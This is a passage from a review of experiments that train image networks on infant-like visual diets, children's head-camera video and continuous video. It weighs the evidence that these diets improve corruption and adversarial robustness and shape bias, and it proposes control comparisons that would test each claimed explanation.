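Cai and colleagues also trained CombDiet on about 35,000 frames of one child's head-camera video from the SAYCam collection. They tried two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and DINO, training a ResNet and a self-attention network (ViT) with each. The corruption errors below are for SAYCam pictures. The shuffled networks went through the stages of the first phase in random order.

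| Method and network | Error, CombDiet | Error, shuffled | Error, standard | Shape bias, CombDiet | Shape bias, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 29.1% | 19.8% |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 45.1% | 41.1% |
| DINO, ViT | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 19.2% | 19.1% |
| DINO, ResNet | 80.4 | 100.3 | 91.8 | 24.0% | 19.3% |

CombDiet had the lowest corruption error for all four networks. It also gave the highest accuracy on clean SAYCam pictures, where the SimCLR ResNet reached 63.0%, against 54.9% with standard training. On clean ImageNet pictures, however, standard training was slightly more accurate for two of the networks.

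CombDiet differs from standard training in more than image quality. The standard networks were not trained to match neighbouring frames, so some of CombDiet's lead may come from that training. The SimCLR schedule also lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 during the early stages. Temperature controls how much the loss concentrates on the pictures that are hardest for the network to tell apart. If standard training kept the temperature fixed, this difference could explain more of the gain.

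Cai and colleagues describe the shape biases as human-like, but the highest is 45.1%, and people score about 96%. Two of the increases are small enough that variation between training runs could easily explain them. The scores are also not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, because Cai and colleagues used only three object classes and a different rule for choosing which pictures to count.

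Silhouettes, which contain no texture, gave no consistent result either. Compared with standard training, CombDiet raised the DINO ViT's score from 51.1% to 62.2%, left the DINO ResNet's at 46.7%, and lowered the SimCLR ResNet's from 54.4% to 41.1%. The SimCLR ResNet's score fell even though its shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures had risen. With three classes, guessing scores 33.3%. The reported percentages fit a test of about 30 silhouettes, in which case the SimCLR ResNet's drop would amount to four pictures and the test would be too small to support strong conclusions in either direction.

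The gains from CombDiet were also less consistent on CO3D than on SAYCam. With 50 categories, it cut the SimCLR ResNet's corruption error from 84.0 to 70.3. The DINO ResNet's error hardly changed, from 76.6 to 76.2, and its clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.1%. Cai and colleagues say they designed CombDiet for clips of one large, central object, and that its value in cluttered first-person video is an open question.

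They also tested depth perception, which a network might need to separate an object from its background. When trained on SAYCam, all four networks were better at judging which of two things in a drawn scene was closer with CombDiet than with standard training. Another test simulated the visual cliff, a classic experiment in which babies hesitate to crawl over an apparent drop, but it used only three scenes and adds little evidence. The work supports a claim about corruption robustness and offers some uneven evidence about shape, but none of the tests included an adversarial attack.

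### Order or mixture?

Katzhendler and Weinshall's objection applies to all these diets. Many training methods already use data augmentation, such as blurring or fading some pictures at random, to make a network more robust. If a developmental diet only adds more variety, the pictures need not follow the order in which a child's sight improves. The natural control is to train on the same degraded pictures in shuffled order.

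Lu and colleagues shuffled the levels of blur, contrast and colour across the epochs of DVD-B. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in chronological order kept a markedly higher shape bias than the one trained in shuffled order, and this held when averaged over three training runs. Both networks had seen the same mixture of images by the end of training, so the difference at that point is evidence that order affects shape bias.

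For colour, Cai and colleagues' results allow a rough separation of the effect of the degraded pictures from the effect of their order. The SimCLR ResNet trained on CO3D had a corruption error of 90.8 with full-colour pictures alone. Adding the pale pictures in random order lowered the error to 87.3, and using the developmental order lowered it to 84.8. In this case, the pale pictures account for 3.5 points of the improvement and their order for 2.5.

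The reversed order, from colourful to pale, gave 94.1, worse than never fading the pictures. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that a wrong order impairs learning. The score may also be lower because training ended on pale pictures while the test used full-colour ones, the same problem that affects the sharp-to-blurred order in the face experiment. Training only on the first, most degraded stage also did worse than the full schedule, so the later, better pictures are needed too.

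In the SAYCam results, the shuffled networks did no better on corrupted images than standard ones in three of four cases. That could mean the benefit comes entirely from order, but shuffling can also make training fail. When Cai and colleagues trained the DINO ViT on 50 CO3D categories, the shuffled version reached only 16.8% accuracy, while CombDiet and standard training both reached about 80%. A gap that large is stronger evidence of unstable training than of any benefit from infant-like vision. The smaller gaps in the SimCLR results are better evidence about the effect of order.

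Gradually improving image quality seems useful for these networks, but matching the precise timing of infant development matters little. Cai and colleagues compared their schedule, which spends more epochs on the early stages, with one that gives each stage equal time. For the SimCLR ViT, accuracy on clean pictures was 62.8% against 62.6% for colour, and 54.4% against 54.0% for blur. The difference was larger for the combined diet, at 64.4% against 62.4%. Extending the degraded phase of CombDiet from 30% to 70% of training lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 73.1%.

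The order in which human sight develops may have a practical reason, even where a random mixture of images works as well for a network. Lu and colleagues point out that a network can be trained before it is used, but people have to use their sight while they are still learning. A child can get by with months of poor sight because adults look after it, while an adult whose vision became blurred and grey at random moments would be in danger.

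Training on degraded images accounts for part of the gain in corruption robustness and shape bias, and the order of the images appears to add to it, though the size of each contribution varies between networks. These effects have not been separated for adversarial robustness, because Lu and colleagues report the shuffled control only for shape bias. They have released their code, so other researchers could run PGD on the shuffled and chronological networks at budgets from 0.001 up to 4/255. If both resisted equally well, random augmentation with low-contrast images would provide the same protection, and the developmental order would matter only for shape.

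## Experiments that train on children's head-camera footage and continuous video

Video from a camera on a child's head has the first-person viewpoint, everyday surroundings and continuity that the developmental diet lacks.

Most experiments of this kind use SAYCam, a collection of video from head cameras that three children wore for one or two hours a week from about 6 to 32 months old. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) reports 221 hours of video from child S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. The video is 640 by 480 pixels, at 25 or 30 frames per second. When annotators noted what child S was looking at, "mom" and "book" came up most often. Newer collections such as BabyView follow more children and use a sharper camera.

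The footage covers very little of a childhood. Orhan and colleagues estimate that it amounts to about one week of visual experience, spread over two years, and that matching what a child of two and a half has seen would take roughly a hundred times as much. By a more generous count, which assumes that a child is awake for 12 hours a day, the 221 hours from child S amount to 18 days, or about 2% of the recording period.

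SAYCam footage differs from what an infant sees. Recording starts at six months, after the blurriest period of infant vision, and the camera's sharpness doesn't change as the child's eyesight improves. The camera also follows the head, which doesn't always point where the child is looking.

### Learning from video without labels

Most of the footage has no labels, so a network has to learn from the video itself. Orhan and colleagues developed temporal classification, which cuts a child's video into episodes of equal length and trains the network to predict which episode a frame came from. Their best network used episodes of 288 seconds, which would divide the footage from child S into about 2,760 episodes. Within an episode, the angle of view changes constantly, but the room and the main objects mostly stay the same. The network therefore predicts the episode better if it learns to recognize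 things that change slowly.

Any feature that marks an episode will help the network identify it, including features unrelated to objects. Some SAYCam videos have a time stamp along the bottom, so Orhan and colleagues cropped it out of the frames. The colour of the evening light could also reveal the episode, and cropping doesn't remove that.

Contrastive learning uses pairs of views instead of episodes. The network turns each view into a list of numbers $z$, and training makes the lists for two views of one scene, $i$ and $j$, more similar to each other than to the lists for other images $n$:

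$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)}{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j)+\sum_n \exp(z_i\cdot z_n)}$$

Suppose there are two other images, each with a similarity of 1 to view $i$. If the matching view has a similarity of 3, the loss is 0.24. If the matching view also has a similarity of 1, the network can't distinguish it from the other two, and the loss rises to 1.10.

Orhan and colleagues trained two versions. In the static version, both views are altered copies of one frame. In the temporal version, a frame's immediate neighbours also count as matching views. The static version makes no use of continuity, so it would learn just as well if the frames were shuffled beforehand.

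Orhan and colleagues tested the networks by training linear probes on about 58,000 labelled frames from child S, divided into 26 classes. Temporal classification beat both contrastive versions, and in some tests it also beat a network trained on ImageNet. Networks trained on footage from child A or Y recognised things in S's world well, so they had not merely memorised one home. In heatmaps for "cat", the regions that mattered often extended beyond the cat, which suggests the network also used the surroundings.

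SAYCam networks do less well on a broader comparison. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) found that they reached 65% to 70% of the performance of a network trained on all of ImageNet, about the same as a network trained on a tenth of ImageNet. Training on footage from all three children gave almost the same score as training on footage from S alone (70.2% and 69.7%).

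The timing of the frames also carries information. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), networks trained on SAYCam clips recognised actions about as well as networks trained on the same amount of varied YouTube video. On one of the two action tests, a version that used only single frames did much worse. All these results measure accuracy, which is weak evidence of resistance to attack.

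### An attack on networks trained on SAYCam

The most direct test of adversarial robustness is Kong and Norcia's *Are Models Trained on Temporally-Continuous Data Streams More Adversarially Robust?* (2021). They pretrained some networks on SAYCam frames and others on ImageNet, then attacked both groups on a 26-way classification of labelled SAYCam frames. The SAYCam group was more robust across several training objectives. They conclude that researchers who want more robust models should put more effort into datasets that resemble what infants see.

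Their abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size or the perturbation budget.

Kong and Norcia motivate their study with findings that newborn chicks develop more invariant visual representations when their early visual experience is more continuous. Experimenters can control what a chick sees from the day it hatches, so they can test the effect of continuity more cleanly than any study of children could. But invariance here means recognising an object despite a change such as a new viewing angle, and a chick could do that and still be vulnerable to a small, deliberate change to an image.

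The comparison between SAYCam and ImageNet is much less controlled, partly because the test images came from SAYCam, the same collection used to pretrain one group of networks. The 26 classes match the set that Orhan and colleagues labelled, and those frames all come from child S. If the pretraining used S's footage, the SAYCam networks had probably seen the same rooms and toys, and perhaps nearly identical frames.

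A network can look robust simply because its test images resemble its training images. Suppose that, in each of two networks, every 0.001 added to the attack budget reduces the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival by one point. If the lead starts at 6 points in the network trained on footage of the child's home and 3 points in the other, the first network fails at a budget of 0.006 and the second at 0.003. The first looks twice as robust, although its features are no harder to disturb. On ImageNet photographs, the second might look more robust.

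A SAYCam network may also have higher clean accuracy, since temporal classification sometimes beat ImageNet training on these labelled frames. If an attack reduces one network's accuracy from 80% to 40% and another's from 70% to 35%, the first has higher robust accuracy, but each has lost half its correct answers.

The ImageNet group may also be an unusually weak comparison. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) found that networks pretrained on ImageNet keep non-robust features when adapted to a new task. The SAYCam group might therefore be more robust than the ImageNet group even if training on SAYCam did not improve robustness, because pretraining on ImageNet reduced it.

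Such differences in robustness can arise between datasets unrelated to human vision. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that networks trained on handwritten digits were more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10. Tests on blends of the two kinds of image showed that both the images and the task contributed to the difference. Pretraining on one dataset before training on the other also changed robustness, in ways the researchers had not expected.

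Even if SAYCam does make networks more robust, its continuity may not be the reason, because it also differs from other training sets in viewpoint, objects, variety and image quality. For example, motion blur and video compression can remove faint, fine detail, much as the contrast threshold of Lu and colleagues does. If any of Kong and Norcia's training objectives ignored time, as static contrastive learning does, continuity can't explain the advantage of networks trained with those objectives.

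Separate comparisons could test each explanation:

| Possible reason for the SAYCam advantage | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The test frames resemble the pretraining footage | Attack both groups on ImageNet photographs as well |
| The networks know the child's home | Pretrain on A and Y, then attack on frames from S |
| The camera removes fine detail | Pretrain on ImageNet photographs with matching blur, resolution and compression |
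| ImageNet pretraining does harm | Add a network with no pretraining |
| The video is continuous | Compare static and temporal contrastive learning on the same SAYCam frames |

The last comparison most directly addresses the question in Kong and Norcia's title, because it keeps the frames the same and changes only whether training uses their timing. Orhan and colleagues had already trained both kinds of network, so the remaining work is mostly to attack them at a range of budgets and check the result with AutoAttack.

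No one appears to have published a replication of the study. *Building and evaluating computational models of the mammalian visual system* (Kong, 2023) still suggests that less brittle models will need the continuous input that animals receive. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the SAYCam result is weak evidence for it.

### Pretraining on selected web video

Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, used continuous video but chose it to match ImageNet's categories rather than a child's surroundings. For each of the 1,000 categories, they collected 5,000 online clips with a matching title. They kept a clip only if an ImageNet classifier recognised the category in at least one of the first 100 frames, which left 1.18 million.

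The VITO method trains a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning on frames from the same 2.56 seconds of a clip. A small extra component learns which parts of a frame are likely to be stable over time and distinctive. Training also applies the usual random crops, blurs and colour changes to the frames.

They tested VITO on two sets of difficult natural images. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, which researchers sometimes call "natural adversarial examples". ImageNet-Vid-Robust, from *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (2021), tests whether a classifier still gives the right answer on neighbouring frames of a video.

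| Network | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Clearest video frame | Within ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | 76.1% | 2.2% | 67.7% | 52.4% |
| DINO, on photographs | 75.3% | 5.0% | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Adversarially trained | – | 2.1% | 65.2% | 51.6% |
| VIVI, on video | 62.6% | 0.5% | 57.9% | 36.5% |
| CycleContrast, on video | 55.6% | 0.4% | 50.4% | 30.1% |
| VITO, on video | 66.2% | 5.4% | 70.6% | 57.2% |

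VITO did best on both tests despite being about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean ImageNet photographs. But its lead over DINO on ImageNet-A was tiny. On video, its accuracy fell by 13.4 points from the clearest frame to the nearby ones, about the same as DINO's (13.2) and the adversarially trained network's (13.6), so much of its advantage was already present on the clearest frame.

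Video alone isn't enough, because the two video-trained networks other than VITO did worse than every network trained on photographs. Parthasarathy and colleagues attribute VITO's success partly to the selection of clips. That selection removes much of what distinguishes a child's view, such as floors, half-hidden furniture and long stretches in which nothing happens.

VITO also lost less accuracy than the other networks on pictures with simulated fog, poor focus and motion blur. At the highest severity, its accuracy fell about 10 points less than the ordinary network's. But VITO's accuracy on clean pictures was about 10 points lower to begin with, so the two networks would end up with nearly the same accuracy on the damaged pictures.

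*Towards aligning artificial and biological vision systems with self-supervised representation learning* (Parthasarathy, 2024) includes the kind of control that the SAYCam comparison lacks. One version of VITO used the same clips but formed each pair from a single frame, and it lost much more accuracy under corruption than the versions that matched frames from different times. Even a version trained on AudioSet, a noisier video collection, was more robust than the networks that learned from single frames.

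This is good evidence that matching moments across time contributes to corruption robustness, although the test again measures the drop from clean accuracy. Training mixes frames from thousands of unrelated clips, and the continuity lasts less than three seconds, whereas a child's visual experience is continuous over minutes and hours.

VITO's errors were also more like people's on pictures that force a viewer to rely on shape, such as edge drawings. Its error consistency with people was 0.422, compared with 0.389 for the adversarially trained network and 0.329 for the ordinary one. R3M, which trained on first-person video of everyday activities, scored only 0.054. It also classified only 13.3% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, and Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that its training video had too little in common with ImageNet's categories.

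None of these tests used a gradient attack, and there is reason to doubt that the gains would carry over to one. When a camera pans across a chair, pixel values near the edges can change by far more than 4/255. A network that matches frames learns to tolerate such changes, but they follow patterns that depend on the chair's shape and the camera's movement. An attacker can choose any combination of changes to an image's 150,528 values, including many that no movement would produce and that the network may never have learned to ignore.

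### Straightening the path of a video

Training a network to represent neighbouring video frames the same way helps it identify objects, but also encourages it to discard where an object is and how large it looks. Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024), in *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, tried an objective that lets the representation change over time, as long as it changes predictably.

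As a video plays, the network's output traces a path through a space with many dimensions. The path of the raw pixels is usually very curved. Experiments on people and macaques suggest that the visual system makes it straighter, which would help with prediction because a straight line is easy to extend. Niu and colleagues trained networks to do the same by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{straightness}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(z_{t+1}-z_t)\cdot(z_{t+2}-z_{t+1})}{\|z_{t+1}-z_t\|\;\|z_{t+2}-z_{t+1}\|}\right]$$

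where $z_t$ is the output for frame $t$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between one step and the next. If three outputs lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the two steps point the same way and the fraction is 1. If the third output is at (1, 1), the path turns a right angle and the fraction is 0. On a straight path with equal steps, the next output is $2z_{t+1}-z_t$, which gives (2, 0) in this example.

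A network could get a perfect score by mapping every video to the same line, so Niu and colleagues added two terms that make each output number vary between images and keep the numbers from duplicating one another.

They made their training videos from still pictures. For CIFAR-10, they moved or resized a cropping window over three frames and gradually changed the brightness and colour. They then compared straightening with an objective that makes the frames' outputs the same, using the same network design and dataset for both and tuning each objective for its best recognition accuracy.

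Niu and colleagues report that the straightened representations were more robust to noise and adversarial attacks. Adding the straightness term to other self-supervised methods made them more robust too. They compared against networks that had no adversarial training, so the results don't show that straightening can compete with it.

This experiment tests continuity more cleanly than the SAYCam comparison, because neither group has an advantage in content, viewpoint or camera quality. The difference comes from how training uses the sequence of frames. The method depends on their order. In a test on moving handwritten digits, a network trained on shuffled frames learned little of use.

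Other researchers had already observed the reverse effect, that training networks to tolerate noise or adversarial perturbations makes their responses straighter. Both effects might come from something more basic, such as a representation that changes smoothly as the image changes. Either way, the result supports a training objective that exploits continuity. It is not evidence that training on what children see would help, since the "videos" were made by sliding a window across tiny photographs. A natural next step would be to train a network on SAYCam with the straightening objective and test it against adversarial attacks.

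### How far current training is from a child's experience

Networks trained on SAYCam learn very differently from the child who wore the camera. The best network from Orhan and colleagues took frames at five per second, went through the footage six times and processed 732 frames at once. If those frames were drawn at random from all of child S's footage, neighboring frames would be about 18 minutes apart in the recording on average. For a child, 732 frames at five per second would cover about two and a half minutes of one scene, seen only once.

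The training also used artificial changes to colour, which Orhan and colleagues list as an unrealistic feature of their method. With CombDiet, Cai and colleagues likewise repeated their SAYCam frames many times. In all these studies, the network learns from the continuity of the footage only if the training objective pairs or groups nearby frames. The network also does not receive the footage in the order a child would see it.

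In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a single video as it played, without shuffling, artificial alterations or batches of unrelated frames. This is very difficult because consecutive frames are so alike. Each update to the weights reflects almost the same picture as the last, so the network, unlike a child, can adapt too closely to the current scene and lose what it learned from earlier ones.

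Research on learning from a child's sights and sounds together is also at an early stage. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) proposes a benchmark for models that learn to link images and language from head-camera video of infants and adults. It notes that the field has had no standard way to measure progress. It also cites research suggesting that models trained on curated web data do poorly on such footage, where people often talk about things out of view.

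These difficulties limit what anyone can conclude about how a child's experience affects adversarial robustness. The obvious experiment would be to train one network on SAYCam once, in order, and another on the same frames in random order, then attack both. With current methods, the network trained in order would probably learn much less, so it would give few correct answers for a PGD attack to change.

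## Experiments that change which objects and scenes are shown

Training on a child's video changes viewpoint, objects and continuity together. Experiments with still images can change only the content, such as the lighting in a room, an object's surroundings, the categories the network learns, or how many sides of an object are shown. Most of these experiments test how well a network performs under new conditions or how closely it resembles people, and few include an adversarial attack.

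### Rooms in different light, materials and viewpoints

People see the same few rooms repeatedly, in changing light and from many positions, and they usually see objects surrounded by other objects. A typical ImageNet photograph shows one centred object from one viewpoint. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether these two differences explain why networks struggle with unfamiliar conditions.

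The Human Visual Diet dataset (HVD) contains about 300,000 images rendered from 3D computer models of 1,288 real rooms, covering 13 kinds of indoor object. It has 15 parts, or domains, with five each for lighting, materials and viewpoint. The 250 materials, which include woods, fabrics and metals, are split into five sets of 50, one for each material domain, and are assigned to objects at random within each domain. The lighting domains differ in outdoor light and in the hue of indoor lamps, and the viewpoint domains differ in the height at which the camera points.

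Madan and colleagues reserved one domain of each kind for testing. They started with a ResNet-18 (a smaller version of ResNet-50) pretrained on ImageNet, then trained it on one to four of the remaining domains. They kept the number of training images the same, so any improvement came from greater variety rather than more images.

| What is new in the test images | Accuracy after one domain | Accuracy after four domains |
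|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% |

Altered photographs of objects on a turntable gave the same pattern, with accuracy on new materials rising from 36% to 96%.

The benefits were fairly specific to the kind of variation used in training. Training on one kind and testing on another usually lowered accuracy by 10% or more, compared with training on the kind being tested. Training on images re-rendered in different visual styles, much as Geirhos and colleagues did with paintings, improved performance on new materials less than training on actual changes of material did. Adversarial perturbations are another kind of variation, and they look nothing like changes in lighting or material. If training on varied lighting transfers poorly to new materials, there is little reason to expect it to improve robustness to PGD attacks.

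### How the network uses the surroundings

Madan and colleagues built a two-stream network called HDNet to make use of the rest of the room. One stream receives a close crop of the object and the other receives the whole image. A cross-attention component, which relates parts of one stream to parts of the other, combines them into a prediction that takes the surroundings into account. HDNet also makes a prediction from the object alone, estimates a confidence score for it, and uses that score to weight the two predictions. A clear view of a chair can therefore outweigh a misleading background. During training, a contrastive loss makes the representations of objects from the same category more similar across changes of light, material or viewpoint.

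HDNet scored 98% on new lighting, 94% on new materials and 83% on new viewpoints. When both of its streams received only the object, the scores fell to 97%, 85% and 77%, so the surroundings helped most with new materials. Heavily blurring the surroundings also reduced accuracy on new materials, from 94% to 83%.

In another comparison, adding a second stream to a ResNet raised its accuracy on new materials from 64% to 83%. The paper attributes this gain to context, but some of it may come from more varied training data. The paper says that both versions were trained on four domains, yet it also reports 64% for a ResNet trained on one domain. The one-stream scores for lighting and viewpoint match the one-domain scores too. The ResNet trained on four domains reached 89% on new materials without seeing the surroundings.

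Madan and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on rendered images and tested them on 350 real photographs. HDNet, which was trained on human-like data, scored 69%, while the best network trained without such data scored 51%. The two networks differed in design as well as training data. The photographs show rooms that the researchers had reconstructed, so familiar layouts may have helped HDNet.

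Reliance on context could make a network easier to attack, because an attacker could try to change its answer by altering the room and leaving the object untouched. The argument for human-like data partly assumes that varied experience teaches a network to ignore contextual cues, such as the green lawn behind a dog. But people use context, and HDNet becomes more accurate by using it too. Madan and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so the effect on robustness is unknown. They mention attacks only in their discussion, as one problem that similar visual diets might help solve.

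### Searching for a bad viewpoint

Madan and colleagues chose the test lighting in HVD without regard to the network's weaknesses, so coping with new lighting does not show that the network can resist an attacker who targets those weaknesses.

The gap between the two can be large even when the attacker is limited to ordinary lighting and camera positions. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, with 1,000 views of each. They sampled the camera and lighting settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so that no viewpoint was over-represented in the training images. All the objects had the same plain material and background, so a network could not use either to identify the category.

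The CMA-Search method starts from a correctly classified image and looks for a small change to the camera or the light that causes an error. It uses an evolutionary search, which tries many settings and concentrates on the promising ones, so it needs no gradients.

| Network | Errors found by moving the camera | Average camera movement, as share of range | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
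| ResNet-18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 53% | 2.22% | 25% |
| Self-attention network (ViT) | 85% | 1.34% | 65% |

The two networks in the middle rows are designed to tolerate small image shifts, but they were still easy to fool. The ResNet-18 classified about 75% of random images correctly after training on the same objects. If the search finds an error near 71% of those correctly classified images, only about a fifth of all images are both classified correctly and robust to small camera movements.

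The networks had trained on the full range of light and viewpoint, yet small, deliberate changes within that range still caused them to make errors. This is evidence that varied experience is not enough to make networks robust. The result does not measure their robust accuracy under pixel attacks, because even a slight camera movement can change pixels by more than those attacks usually allow.

More data might eventually help. In a much simpler problem with two classes of random points, Madan and colleagues found that networks became robust once the training set was large enough. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of points needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions even 10 million points were too few. The starting weights also mattered. The search fooled one robust network in about 14% of cases, but fooled networks retrained from new starting weights in 99%. A diet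 experiment that reports one training run could therefore be misleading.

The HVD experiment would be easy to extend to pixel attacks. The networks trained on one domain and on four domains were given the same number of images, so attacking both with PGD at a range of perturbation sizes would test whether variety itself adds protection. The comparison would need test images that both networks classify correctly, since their clean accuracies differ.

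### Everyday categories

Ecoset, which Lu and colleagues used for much of their work on the developmental diet, changes the categories a network learns. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision*, built it because the standard ImageNet categories include 120 breeds of dog but no category for people.

They scored English nouns by how often they occur in American film and television subtitles and by how concrete people judge them to be:

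$$\text{FCI} = 0.5\,\frac{\text{frequency}}{\text{maximum frequency}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{concreteness}}{\text{maximum concreteness}}$$

The researchers considered only nouns with a concreteness rating of at least 4 out of 5, such as "strawberry" but not "hope". From the 3,500 highest-scoring nouns, they kept basic-level categories such as "dog" and dropped narrower ones ("terrier"), broader ones ("animal") and parts of objects ("wheel"). They also required at least 700 pictures of each category, which left 565.

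About 94% of Ecoset's pictures come from the larger ImageNet database, although only 12.7% also appear in the standard 1,000-category version. Ecoset therefore changes what the network has to name much more than the style of photograph. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not reflect the first-person views of infants or adults, and that its categories favour Western cultures.

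They trained ten copies each of two networks on Ecoset and ten on standard ImageNet. One network was AlexNet and the other was vNet, whose units cover areas of the image similar in size to those covered by neurons along the human visual pathway. They then compared the networks with people by representational similarity analysis. For pictures $i$ and $j$, with responses $r_i$ and $r_j$, the dissimilarity is

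$$d_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_i, r_j)$$

92 pictures form 4,186 pairs. If a brain area responds similarly to a dog and a cat but differently to a chair, a good model should do the same. The comparison measures how closely the network's ranking of all the pairs by similarity matches the ranking from brain scans, without adjusting the network to fit.

The table gives the largest increase from Ecoset training in the final layers. The increases are in percentage points of explainable variance, roughly the part of one person's data that other people's data can predict.

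| Human data | AlexNet | vNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brain responses of 5 people to 1,200 natural scenes | 13 | 17 |
| Brain responses of 15 people to 92 objects | 12 | 9 |
| Similarity judgments by 16 people of the same 92 objects | 6.8 | 5.7 |

Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest. For vNet, the improvement remained when both datasets had 565 categories and the same number of pictures per category, so differences in those numbers do not explain it. The improvement was largest for people and animals, even though a smaller share of Ecoset's categories are animate (19%, compared with 39% in standard ImageNet). This suggests that the choice of categories matters more than the amount of training on animals.

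They report no test of adversarial or corruption robustness and leave a comparison with human errors to future work. The similarity scores come from unaltered pictures. A network could represent dogs as similar to cats and unlike chairs, as people do, and still represent a picture of a dog as similar to chairs after a tiny perturbation.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacked networks trained on Ecoset to test eye-like sampling of the image, not the effect of the categories. The ordinary network in Lu and colleagues' attack tests was fragile even to tiny perturbations. If it was one of the networks they trained on Ecoset, the dataset's everyday categories gave it little protection.

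A comparison of Ecoset and ImageNet networks would have to account for how similar each dataset's categories are. Changing a network's answer from one breed of terrier to another probably takes a smaller perturbation than changing it from a dog to a chair. A random 565 of the standard ImageNet categories would include about 68 dog breeds, so the Ecoset network could look more robust only because it has fewer similar categories to confuse. The comparison would be fairer if an attack on a dog image counted as successful only when the ImageNet network no longer classified the image as any breed of dog.

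### A mixture of usual and unusual views

A child and an adult can get quite different training images from the same toy. In *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, Tsutsui, Crandall and Yu (2021) recorded head-camera video and eye movements while children and their parents played together with 24 toys. They summarised each view with GIST, a set of simple measurements that depends on an object's orientation, and calculated the distance between every pair of views of the same toy.

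The children's views of the toys varied more than their parents' views. The difference was large for a toy car, which looks quite different from each side, and smaller for a simpler doll. Both groups saw a core of typical views, but the children also saw unusual ones, such as the underside of the car. The toys took up more of the children's field of view.

Tsutsui and colleagues tested whether this spread helps a network learn by dividing the children's images into a similar set and a diverse set, then training networks on different mixtures of the two. The test images showed the same toys from a standard third-person view. With 25 training images per toy, accuracy was about 52% for diverse images alone and 32% for similar ones alone. A mixture did better than either. With 100 or 200 images per toy, networks trained on 75% similar and 25% diverse images did as well as those trained on the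 children's original data. With 25 or 50, the original data gave better results than every mixture, so the children's views have some other useful property that the mixtures didn't reproduce.

Tsutsui and colleagues also tried the idea outside the playroom, training networks on ordinary photographs from 12 categories and testing them on pictures of 3D models. The best mixture of similar and diverse photographs gave higher accuracy than a random selection. Researchers might therefore improve datasets built from web searches by controlling how similar or diverse the images are, rather than just collecting more.

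None of these tests included an adversarial attack. Training on unusual views of a car should discourage a network from relying on a detail visible only from the front, but not from relying on a fine paint pattern that covers the whole car.

### Digits, objects and blends of the two

*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* did measure the effect of training data under attack, using CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Networks usually classify digits more accurately than objects, so the researchers used a measure that allows for different starting points. If $f(\varepsilon)$ is a network's accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, its robustness over the range from $\varepsilon_0$ to $\varepsilon_1$ is

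$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

$R$ is the average accuracy over the range divided by the accuracy at its start. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%, the average is 60% and $R$ is 0.75. A straight-line fall from 70% to 35% also gives 0.75. A measure like this would also help compare SAYCam and ImageNet networks.

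The researchers trained 20 copies of each of three network designs on each dataset, using the same sets of starting weights. They attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3, where 0.3 is about 77 of 255 pixel intensity levels.

To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, they also averaged each digit picture with an object picture, giving, for example, a faint 7 over a faint ship. Some networks learned to name the digit and others the object. The table gives $R$ at the end of training.

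| Images and task | LeNet (small convolutional network) | ResNet-50 | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits alone | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blends, naming the digit | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Objects alone | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blends, naming the object | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On the blended images, networks that named the digit were much more robust than networks that named the object. Both were given images drawn in the same way, so this difference comes from the task. Networks that named digits were also more robust when trained and tested on digits alone, which the researchers attribute to the image distribution.

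Lost contrast may explain that effect. Averaging two pictures halves the contrast of the digit, so a perturbation half as large can hide it. Blending cut $R$ for digits by about half in all three designs, roughly what the loss of contrast alone might produce. The result is therefore less informative about whether complicated scenes make networks fragile.

They also trained networks on one dataset and then the other. Learning objects before digits barely changed the final $R$ for digits, which went from 0.52 to 0.50 for LeNet and from 0.31 to 0.32 for the network with one hidden layer, and did not change significantly for ResNet-50. The researchers found this counterintuitive because people usually learn from objects before they learn written symbols. Learning digits before objects made LeNet slightly more robust and the other two networks slightly less robust. Early training had only small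 effects on the final networks here, whereas the developmental diet had a lasting effect on shape bias.

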